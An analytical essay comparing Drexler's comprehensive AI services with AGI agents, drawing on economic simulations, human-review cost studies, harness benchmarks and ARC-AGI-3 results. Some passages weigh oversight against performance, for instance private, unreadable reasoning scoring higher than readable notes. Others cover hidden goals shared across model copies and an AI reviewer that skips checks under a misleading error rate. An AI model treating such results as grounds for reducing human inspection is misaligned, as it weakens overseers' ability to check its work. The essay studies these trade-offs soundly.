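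Tool World came out ahead in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributed this to runs in which agents were scarce and not very productive. The result may also come from the research equations, which include the boost human researchers get from AI tools in Tool World but omit it in Agent World. An Agent World with hardly any agents therefore has less research than Tool World, though a real economy with a few agents would presumably keep using AI tools.

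The size of the growth gap depended more on the number of human-level AI workers per unit of computing than on any other input. Sytsma labelled this input "highly speculative", and its range covers a factor of 1,000.

Sytsma also found that the benefits were concentrated at high levels of research automation. Where AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth barely improved. Where it made up 90 percent or more, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. Sytsma took this as a sign that partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the share of AI researchers was a result of each run, not something anyone in the model chose. Runs that happened to draw cheap, plentiful agents had both a high share and fast growth, so the pattern doesn't show that a country with a half-automated research sector would grow much faster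 by automating the rest.

### How much safety would justify restraint

Sytsma did not model accidents or misuse, and instead asked how large the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its slower growth.

The calculation discounts future output by 8 percent a year and converts each economy's 1,000 runs into a single guaranteed amount that a planner would value equally. The more the planner dislikes risk, the less the runs with very high growth count. A planner with little aversion to risk would need Tool World's output to be 23 percent higher to find the two economies equally attractive, and a very cautious planner would need it to be 10 percent higher. These increases are worth 2.8 and 1.2 times 2025 GDP, respectively.

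Sytsma considered this a fairly low bar, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. In the same calculation, which puts no value on lives, the least cautious planner would be indifferent between the two worlds if Agent World had about a 10 percent chance of destroying all output from the start. Planners with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or more would not accept any such chance, because their formula treats zero output as infinitely bad.

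If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the safety benefits would have to be larger, worth 2.4 to 7.7 times current GDP. Delay would also be costly, since Sytsma estimated that bringing the takeoff year forward by one year would be worth about 60 percent of GDP in the median case, or roughly 5 percent per month.

### What the model puts a price on

Agent World's lead follows largely from how Sytsma defined the two economies. Tool World can't grow much faster than its population and the ideas of its human researchers allow, but Agent World can, which is why Sytsma calls the result "unsurprising". The simulation shows how large the gap could be under various guesses, but it can't show that AI that only assists people would really be so limited.

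Two further assumptions favour Agent World. The first is that AI agents always work for human benefit, which means that alignment has been solved at no cost. The second is that they are perfect substitutes for people, so enough of them can replace any worker in any job. Without perfect substitution, Amdahl's law applies again, this time to the whole economy, because the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Jones and Tonetti. In it, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks that improve slowly limit growth because more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

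Other forecasters expect less than Sytsma's average. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey that asked economists and AI experts to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. They predicted annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 5.8 percent in Agent World. Forecasters have reached no consensus, and Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent.

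A more basic limitation is that the model's equations don't compare AGI agents with AI services, even though Sytsma describes Agent World as the arrival of AGI and Tool World as a collection of narrow, specialised systems. L_AI is a number of workers, which could be copies of one general system or a million different services that each finish a bounded job and stop. No term in the model represents a system that changes its own weights or pursues an open-ended goal. "Self-replication" means only that cheaper computing supports more workers, and a company that rents more servers whenever prices fall would satisfy that rule.

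Services that act without approval therefore belong in Agent World. The 3.8 percentage points are an estimate of the value of autonomy, which supporters of AGI agents and supporters of AI services can both claim. The safety calculation likewise estimates the loss from giving up all autonomous work, which is much more than Drexler proposed to give up. Estimating the loss from doing without AGI agents would require comparing two versions of Agent World, and Sytsma built only one.

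### Autonomy in paid work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) consists of actual tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning a factory schedule. Its paper reports that the benefit of using a model shrinks after accounting for the time spent reviewing its work and redoing the failures.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the benchmark's figures to calculate how much human review limits the speed-up. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to do a task. If a person reviews everything, the job takes at least 113.5 minutes, so it can be at most about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law with *h* at 27 percent. The speed-up falls to 1.12 times if the expert has to start again whenever GPT-5's work isn't rated better than the expert's own, which happened 61 percent of the time.

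Without any review, the same job would be about 90 times faster, but with GPT-5 much of that gain would have come from passing on work that an expert might have sent back. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so less of its work has to be redone. But it can raise the maximum speedup only slightly as long as people keep reviewing everything at the same pace.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing 220 of these tasks: an expert alone, an expert with AI, and the model GLM 5.2 alone. On tasks where at least one of the model's four attempts matched or beat the assisted expert's work, moving from the unaided expert to the model alone saved 1.24 hours per task. AI assistance accounted for 35 percent of that saving, and removing the expert for the other 65 percent.

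It is hard to know in advance where it will work. The researchers identified those tasks only afterwards, by comparing the results with an expert's. An employer without an expert's version to compare with wouldn't know which of the four attempts to use. The model also matched assisted experts only about half as often as it matched experts working alone. When Zeinali and colleagues credited only tasks on which at least three of the four attempts succeeded, the credited work was worth less than the cost of running the model. The judge was another AI model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

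Accounting shows a similar gap between how quickly agents produce work and how soon that work can be used. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents typically finished audit documents in 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors. Neither figure includes the time a senior auditor would spend reviewing the documents or the time needed to correct mistakes, so *FinancialAuditBench* did not present the difference as time saved.

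Human involvement still improved the quality of office work in the spring of 2026. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use AI agents scored well above fully autonomous agents on tasks involving large collections of files, at every level of difficulty. But the experts worked with the agents rather than only approving their work, so the result doesn't measure the value of a simple approval step.

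Zhu and Wang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, came closer to testing checkpoints. They built a group of AI agents that develops economic theory. Automated gates check for particular kinds of mistake, and people make the decisions that would be hard to reverse. Two evaluators, who didn't know which system had produced which work, preferred this system to one without gates on four of five tasks. Five tasks are very few, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the people contributed. Zhu and Wang concluded that where human judgment is used matters more than how autonomous the agents are overall.

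### When to stop checking

Whether human approval is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Lijo worked this out for someone who checks drafts written by AI. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains a mistake and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. An undetected mistake takes up *c* minutes later, while fixing it now takes *R* minutes. The first minute of checking has about a *q*/κ chance of finding a mistake, which would save *c* − *R* minutes. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only if *q* is greater than κ/(*c* − *R*).

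Suppose a person takes 5 minutes to check each action, 10 minutes to fix a mistake found by checking, and 600 minutes to clean up a mistake that slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/590 of actions, or about 0.85 percent, contain mistakes. A system that makes mistakes less often than this should work without approval.

The employer has to know the error rate, though, and can learn it only by checking. Lijo calculated that the employer would have to check 352 drafts without finding a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below this threshold. This puts a number on Karnofsky's suggestion that people could drop review steps once they had seen them work. If an undetected mistake cost 100 times as much, the employer would need roughly 36,000 drafts without a mistake. A good record can therefore justify autonomy fairly quickly in routine work, but it may never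 be long enough for jobs in which one failure would be catastrophic.

Mistaken trust can waste more time than it saves. Lijo ran an experiment in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs that another had drafted, with wrong figures planted in 30 percent of them. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the experiment, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

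Human reviewers may also get worse at the job. Gwern described how this happened in "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expected people in other fields to lose their skills too, until they introduced more mistakes than they corrected and there was little reason to keep them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agreed that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, but concluded that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as no less important than the capability of the agents.

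A separate AI service can also approve work in place of a person. It can check the work at machine speed, which removes most of the delay without letting any system approve its own output. Results so far are mixed. When ten models each reviewed and corrected 45 audit documents for *FinancialAuditBench*, every model raised the average score, but some documents got worse. In another of Lijo's tests, a cheap model drafted briefs and a stronger one reviewed them. The drafts contained no mistakes, and the pair took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model alone.

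## Composed parts or end-to-end training

Developers can build a system from parts whose roles people choose in advance, such as one model that drafts a brief and another that checks it. In end-to-end training, they instead train one system on the final result and let training determine how it is organized internally.

A machine that turns spoken Spanish into spoken English might have one part that transcribes the Spanish, one that translates the text and one that reads the translation aloud. Text carries little tone of voice, so a sarcastic remark may come out sounding sincere. A network trained from sound to sound can pass along anything that improves the final English, including tone, but it produces no intermediate transcript for people to read.

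Drexler's case assumes that services perform as well as agents. If systems trained end to end regularly outperform systems made of designed parts, that assumption is doubtful, at least for services that people can take apart and inspect.

### Tasks that resist division

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide easily into separable subtasks. Ngo's example was writing the essay itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as Ngo wrote. Ngo couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that did all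 the understanding would pass the result to another that wrote essays.

Ngo accepted modules but objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. People aren't clever enough to know which internal structures work best, so the connections they specify will tend to work less well than those found by training. Drexler can't drop the requirement, because in his model each service must perform a known task. Otherwise, Ngo noted, each lobe of a human brain could count as a service.

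Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI, made a related claim in a reply to Drexler. Soares expected splitting a system into services to go wrong in one of two ways. Either the split would lose whatever makes intelligence work, leaving the separate systems too weak to matter, or one of them would end up with so much general intelligence that it would be as hard to control as an AGI.

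Today's coding agents closely resemble the latter case, since nearly all the ability of a program like *mini-swe-agent* comes from its language model. But that model still works on one bounded job with fixed weights. Soares's claim is a serious objection to the idea that dividing up a system makes it safe, but it has much less to do with whether an AGI agent would be worth more, since a service with a very intelligent component is still a service.

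Drexler never assumed that the components would be unintelligent. His proposal for getting honest answers from superintelligent systems accounts for the possibility that any of them may lie. It relies on many different systems, different information for each, and critics, any one of which could expose a deception. The proposal may or may not work, but it doesn't require limiting each component's intelligence.

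Ngo's essay example has a similar limit. Writing about a theory may require a single system that understands all of it, but the task is bounded, so the system can stop once it has written the essay.

The dilemma is harder to escape for the overseer that combines the services. Ngo thought that an overseer that could combine modules for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably training on very long tasks, to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. In that case, Ngo wrote, their real disagreement was about how competitive such a decomposition would be.

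### Shah's moving frontier

Rohin Shah generalized the objection, arguing that for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of modules, given enough data, computing power and model size. Shah based this mainly on the record of deep learning. End-to-end methods had taken over computer vision and language processing, and in 2019 they seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah suspected that people solve large problems in a structured way because human brains lack the capacity and experience to do without structure.

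Shah conceded that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in their training. A system trained end to end on ordinary motorway traffic might drive well in those conditions but still do worse than a composed system on a flooded road.

Two years later Shah restated the thesis to account for change over time. At any moment, structured systems perform the hardest tasks that AI can do. As data and computing grow, integrated systems take over those tasks, and by then people have found still harder ones that only structured systems can do. Shah expected this to continue until AI was slightly past human level and made no prediction after that.

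A made-up example shows how the frontier moves. Suppose a structured system scores 60 on some task and gains 2 points each time computing power doubles, while an integrated system scores 30 and gains 6. The integrated system catches up after seven and a half doublings. On a harder task, the structured system starts at 40 and the integrated one at 0, and they improve at the same rates as before, so the integrated system needs ten doublings to catch up. Someone comparing them after nine doublings would find the integrated system ahead on the easier task and the structured system ahead on the harder one, and could conclude that either approach is better.

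The word "enough" makes Shah's original thesis nearly impossible to refute, because whenever a structured system does better, a defender can say that the integrated one needed more data. The version with a moving frontier is easier to test. If it's right, the benefit of designed structure on a fixed task should shrink as models improve, but structure should still help on new and harder tasks.

### Drexler's replies

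Drexler accepted that end-to-end training was powerful and expected developers to use it within services. He doubted that it made sense for general ability, because a general system has many purposes. He asked what inputs, outputs and objective anyone would choose for a single network that had to hold a conversation, steer a car and do AI research. Each of those is a separate end-to-end task, and he saw no reason to train one network on all of them.

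Shah and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, because Shah's thesis concerned one task at a time. A world with a separate end-to-end system for every task would fit both their views. Large language models, which perform many tasks after shared training, have since made the answer to Drexler's question less obvious.

Drexler told Shah in correspondence that direct links between distant skills are probably sparse. Organic synthesis, for example, has little to do with ancient Greek, and traffic planning has little to do with celestial mechanics. Drexler thought this sparseness came from the tasks themselves and would hold for any mind, however capable. Shah believed it came from human limitations but admitted he had no good argument for that.

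An example in Drexler's report supports both composed parts and end-to-end training. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely across roads, so a system trained only on driving may see too few cases to learn from. Drexler concluded that the car should draw on a separate model of human behaviour, trained on a wider range of situations. That design is sensible, but it exists because a person noticed that playgrounds matter to driving. A single system trained on both could learn such links without anyone thinking of them first.

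The claim about sparse links is testable in principle. A reader of Shah's summary suggested connecting the internal layers of two networks that learn unrelated tasks, such as playing Super Mario and translating Greek, and measuring how strong the connections become. Training should strengthen the connections if one task's processing helps with the other.

Drexler also allowed for services to be trained jointly and to exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, so they needn't communicate through hand-written interfaces. Another participant in the discussion described how joint training might work, with one service building a general representation of language that a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers all use. Each of them sends its errors back to the language service, which adjusts its representation to reduce them. Developers could train any part of the network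 this way, so many designs are possible between fully separate parts and one fused system.

Shah agreed that there was a range but still worried about opacity. In this example, the shared language representation would become harder for people to read as it adapted to the services that use it.

### A designed strategy against more training

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers an unusually direct comparison of human design with further training. It covers three of the company's models, all trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The first, o1, was a general model. To make the second, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on code and added a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI then tested early versions of the third, o3,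 which had more reinforcement learning but no such strategy.

The strategy for o1-ioi had several stages:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, and keep an input only if at least 75 percent of the model's own checking programs accept it.
3. Group together the programs that give identical outputs on all the tests.
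4. Rank the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests and for groups already tried.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier contests. It also tested the systems on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates competitors.

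| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-designed strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The steps designed around o1-ioi raised its rating by 407 points, and 285 of those came from the simplest step, discarding programs that failed the public tests. But o3, without those steps, rated 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system.

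The olympiad results showed the same pattern. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

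The o3 model had also learned part of the strategy by itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared its output with that of the fast solution. The process still had structure, but that structure came from training rather than from a programmer.

OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the elaborate strategy, so we can't conclude from the figures that the strategy had become useless, only that more training helped more. At the olympiad, o3 also still relied on a very crude selection rule that a person had chosen. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing.

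Later work suggests that designed strategies remain useful for less capable models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a method much like the one OpenAI had abandoned. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. With this method, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight (publicly downloadable) model to reach gold-medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined a designed strategy with further training. The training raised the model's score from a single attempt, and a designed procedure of repeated refinement brought it to gold level within 50 submissions. The same team built another contest-specific pipeline for the 2026 olympiad.

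This is roughly what Shah's moving frontier predicts. Structure lets a model do now what a better-trained model will later do without it, so a developer who can't wait for the better model, or can't afford it, has a good reason to keep designing that structure.

### Does structure matter less as models improve?

Most newer evidence concerns harnesses, also called scaffolds. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, controls how much of the history it receives and sometimes divides up the work. Comparing harnesses measures how much human design adds to a given model. This isn't quite the same as comparing composed systems with integrated ones, because the model inside each harness has usually been trained end to end.

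Richer harnesses now add less to a model's ability to repair known software faults. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, the minimal *mini-swe-agent* scored 76.8 percent and the much richer OpenHands scored 77.6 percent. The trend is less clear than it looks from the Claude scores, because the scores come from different teams with different settings and the survey found a wider gap for versions of GPT-5.

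In a controlled comparison, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models of varying strength on three kinds of software work, using two harnesses, the minimal one and OpenCode, a full commercial-style product. When the task was repairing faults, OpenCode mostly helped the weaker models, and its advantage faded as the models got stronger. But on more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program from scratch, only the stronger models could make good use of its extra features.

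They then added components to the minimal harness one at a time. Structured tools for reading and editing files and task-specific helper agents improved results most reliably. Compressing the history could make results worse, and so could adding general-purpose helpers with roles such as "architecture design". The combined version improved the results of the two strongest models they tried by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points. But all the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that plans at length before acting might need less outside help with planning.

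*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found something similar outside programming. It compared three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold changed a model's score by as much as 28 points, and that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

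These results fit the idea of a moving frontier, with structure helping less over time on familiar repairs but improving results on harder work. They rule out the simpler view that a good enough model makes design pointless. But they come from a single year, and nobody has yet followed the open-ended tasks long enough to see whether the benefit fades there too.

Adding structure doesn't always improve an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 percent. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in a harness made for software work and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. As Ngo would expect, human designers can get the interface badly wrong, but a well-chosen interface can double a model's score regardless of how much end-to-end training the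 model had.

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes 300 trials with three harnesses, two models and 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40 (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). A buyer who compares only success rates would therefore miss most of the effect of a harness's design.

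The boundary between model and harness is also becoming less clear, because developers can train a model with its harness in mind. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites research reporting that this improves agents on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while agents trained in a minimal harness do much worse when their tools change. Designed parts and end-to-end training then work together, since people design the tools and training teaches the model to use them.

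### The price of readable notes

Drexler gave no figure for how much performance a developer gives up to be able to inspect a system. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, happens to provide one. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them, and the score depends on how efficiently the player uses moves compared with a human baseline.

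ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, runs some models in two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model carries its knowledge forward in visible notes and decides what to put in them. The adapted harness uses the developer's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense the history when it gets too long.

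ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100 percent in the adapted harness. It scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model was the same, so the difference of almost 30 points comes from the setup.

ARC Prize published more detail on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested at six settings for how much the model should reason:

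| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

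The effort setting hardly mattered when private reasoning was preserved, but it mattered a great deal when the model had only its notes, and even the maximum setting recovered only part of the lost performance. The readable, notes-only version also cost more at every effort level. On games the model solved in both harnesses, the adapted harness was about 3.7 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens.

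OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief remarks about them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest history once the text passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of dropping it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

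This is very close to Ngo's example of the essay. A player working out an unfamiliar game has an overall impression that keeps changing, and written notes don't capture all of it. The results support Ngo on that point, as well as Shah's view that the better-performing connection is the one outsiders can't inspect.

But transparency probably lowers scores by less than 30 points in general. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so they haven't practised working under the standard harness. A model trained to rely on its notes might write much better ones. OpenAI also keeps the reasoning private by policy, and may well be able to read what ARC Prize can't. The adapted harness gives up inspection by outsiders, which is a smaller loss than exchanging lists of numbers that nobody understands. The comparison also takes place inside one model, whereas Drexler and Shah were arguing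 about links between separate services.

GPT-6 Astra wrote even its visible notes in a shorthand it invented for each game rather than in plain English, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving parts of a mechanism. A patient reader can decode this, but the model had drifted towards notation that was compact and useful to itself, as Shah expected shared representations to do.

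Human-designed help for some games has not always carried over to others. A harness built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 percent on another.

In a further test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. The model built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on screen. These are distinct parts with known jobs, much as Drexler wanted, except that the model chose them. An engineer could test the route-finder alone without understanding the network that wrote it.

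## One broad model or many specialists

The model that wrote route-finders for ARC-AGI-3's mazes can also write ordinary software and operate business programs. Developers could have trained a separate system for each task. Breadth has value if one general model can do many tasks better or more cheaply than a set of specialists.

### Sharing the same faculties

Economies of scope exist when making two things together costs less than making them separately. For example, a bakery with ovens for bread can also sell cakes without buying more ovens.

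People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an engineer both have to read, remember, plan and guess what a client wants. Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that if AI services also turn out to need similar faculties, unifying the services would probably be more efficient than building those faculties again for each one.

Suppose the shared faculties cost F to build, and each of n tasks costs a further s. Building separate systems costs n(F + s) in total, while building one shared system costs F + ns, so sharing saves (n − 1)F. The saving is large if the shared faculties make up most of the cost, and small if the tasks have little in common.

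Ngo also thought that a unified system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than a service. This claim assumes rapid learning as well as breadth, but the cost saving doesn't depend on rapid learning.

### The waste in starting from scratch

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, criticised Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models. Barnett understood the report to say that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, using as little computing power as the task allows. Automation would then spread gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Training a separate model for each task could make sense while training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018. It is very wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations, because developers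 can train one foundation model and adapt it to each task for a small extra cost.

Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. If every task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If general intelligence costs $999 billion once and each task then costs $1 billion, the same ten cost $1.009 trillion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but with general intelligence every later one costs a thousandth as much.

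At those prices, an economy would quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, although Barnett acknowledged that generality actually increases gradually as models grow. Only a few firms could afford the fixed cost. Most important AI systems would be modified versions of those firms' models, so a flaw in one base model could appear in systems throughout the economy.

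Barnett thought the services model needed an update but might still be right at its core. Drexler may never have meant that each service would be trained separately, and another participant in the discussion recalled him saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. But the criticism changes how comprehensive services would be developed. If the services share an expensive base model, somebody has to build that very general model before most of the services exist, and it would also be most of what the builder of an AGI agent needs.

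### One model or one entity

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought Barnett had conceded too little. Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge, unified system. Kokotajlo replied that the field was moving toward the unified system. He argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, received the same upgrades, and had no internal factions. The field had come to consist of three big laboratories with three big models, when it could have developed as a market of separate modules for people to combine.

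In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. That would leave about ten minds to "decide almost everything".

Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies did not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. General ability doesn't rule out a division of labour, since human assistants can do many kinds of work and still hold separate jobs.

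Barnett and Kokotajlo used "unified" in different senses. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each use a copy of the same model to negotiate the price. The copies have a common origin and identical weights but work against each other because their instructions differ. Their common origin still matters for safety, because any hidden goal in the weights would be in every copy.

Kokotajlo's better argument was about where goals come from. Copies of a model can get different goals from their prompts, but they all share the goals they got from training. Kokotajlo expected companies to put more and more of a model's values into its weights, partly on purpose. If that happened, copies with different jobs might share aims that continue after those jobs end, and together they would begin to resemble an AGI agent. But this is a forecast about how companies will train models, and it doesn't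 follow from the models' breadth.

### A broad model in a narrow job

Drexler noted in his 2023 review that developers can give a general model a narrow role. A hospital, for instance, can have one copy of a model summarise patient records and another translate leaflets. Both copies have far more knowledge than their jobs require, and neither needs a goal beyond the next summary or translation.

He also pointed out that language models acquire broad knowledge with little or no action in the world, mostly by predicting text. In 2019 Ngo had expected breadth to come from training agents to interact fairly freely with simulated worlds. Ngo thought systems trained this way would not be naturally bounded, even if people later used them as services. Language models therefore weaken Ngo's argument that a broad system will also be an agent with open-ended goals, but they don't eliminate it, because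 companies now follow text prediction with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Drexler considered reinforcement learning on particular tasks less hazardous than using it to acquire general knowledge.

Broad models do make agents easier to create. Drexler acknowledged that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompts it to.

### How far a training budget goes

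By June 2025 Drexler was arguing that specialists would actually outperform a single giant model. His essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) starts from the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with N parameters, therefore,

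training cost ≈ k × N²

where k is a constant. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead pay for 100 models with 50 billion each. Those 100 models hold ten times as many parameters in total, and each one does about ten times as much work per dollar once it is in use.

Economies of scope reduce this advantage, because all 100 specialists have to learn language and ordinary reasoning. If a share f of each specialist's parameters stores the same material, the collection stores 50f + 5,000(1 − f) billion parameters' worth of distinct material. When f is 80 percent, that is 1,040 billion, or about twice the capacity of the single large model. The collection stores less than the large model only when f exceeds about 91 percent.

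So a collection of specialists could contain more knowledge than a single large model, even with a lot of duplication. But the calculation treats all parameters as interchangeable. If the larger model is better at reasoning, a hundred smaller ones may not match it on a hard problem, however much knowledge they contain between them.

Drexler recognised that the computing budget leaves out the cost of expertise. A good cardiology model needs people who can choose the training data and recognise wrong answers, and those people work in hospitals rather than AI companies. Training one model on everything had therefore been "the path of least resistance", since capital was easier to obtain than time, knowledge and human coordination. He expected AI assistants to guide experts through the work. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular task, also avoids part of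 the cost. Barnett had expected much the same compromise, in which companies would adapt a general model and then compress it to make it cheap to run.

Drexler keeps a role for large general models as coordinators, which makes generality itself a specialty. His example was Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. But only some of the packages contain AI models, so Biomni is better evidence for giving a general model good tools than for training a hundred smaller models.

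### Proteins and laundry

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, argues that the same AI should not both fold proteins and fold laundry. They argue that any system has limited resources, so those it uses for one task are unavailable for others. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training. If two tasks require opposite changes to the same parameters, learning one makes the model worse at the other, which researchers call negative transfer.

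The main example given of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its designers built the training and architecture around that one problem, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They conclude that true generality is impossible in practice and that even human intelligence isn't general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's team replied that real brains never have enough and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

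That reply is fair, but customers don't want solutions to all possible problems. The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including countless problems with no pattern to learn. The tasks people pay for involve the same languages, the same physical laws and the same human preferences. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure. How much structure useful tasks share is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the theorem.

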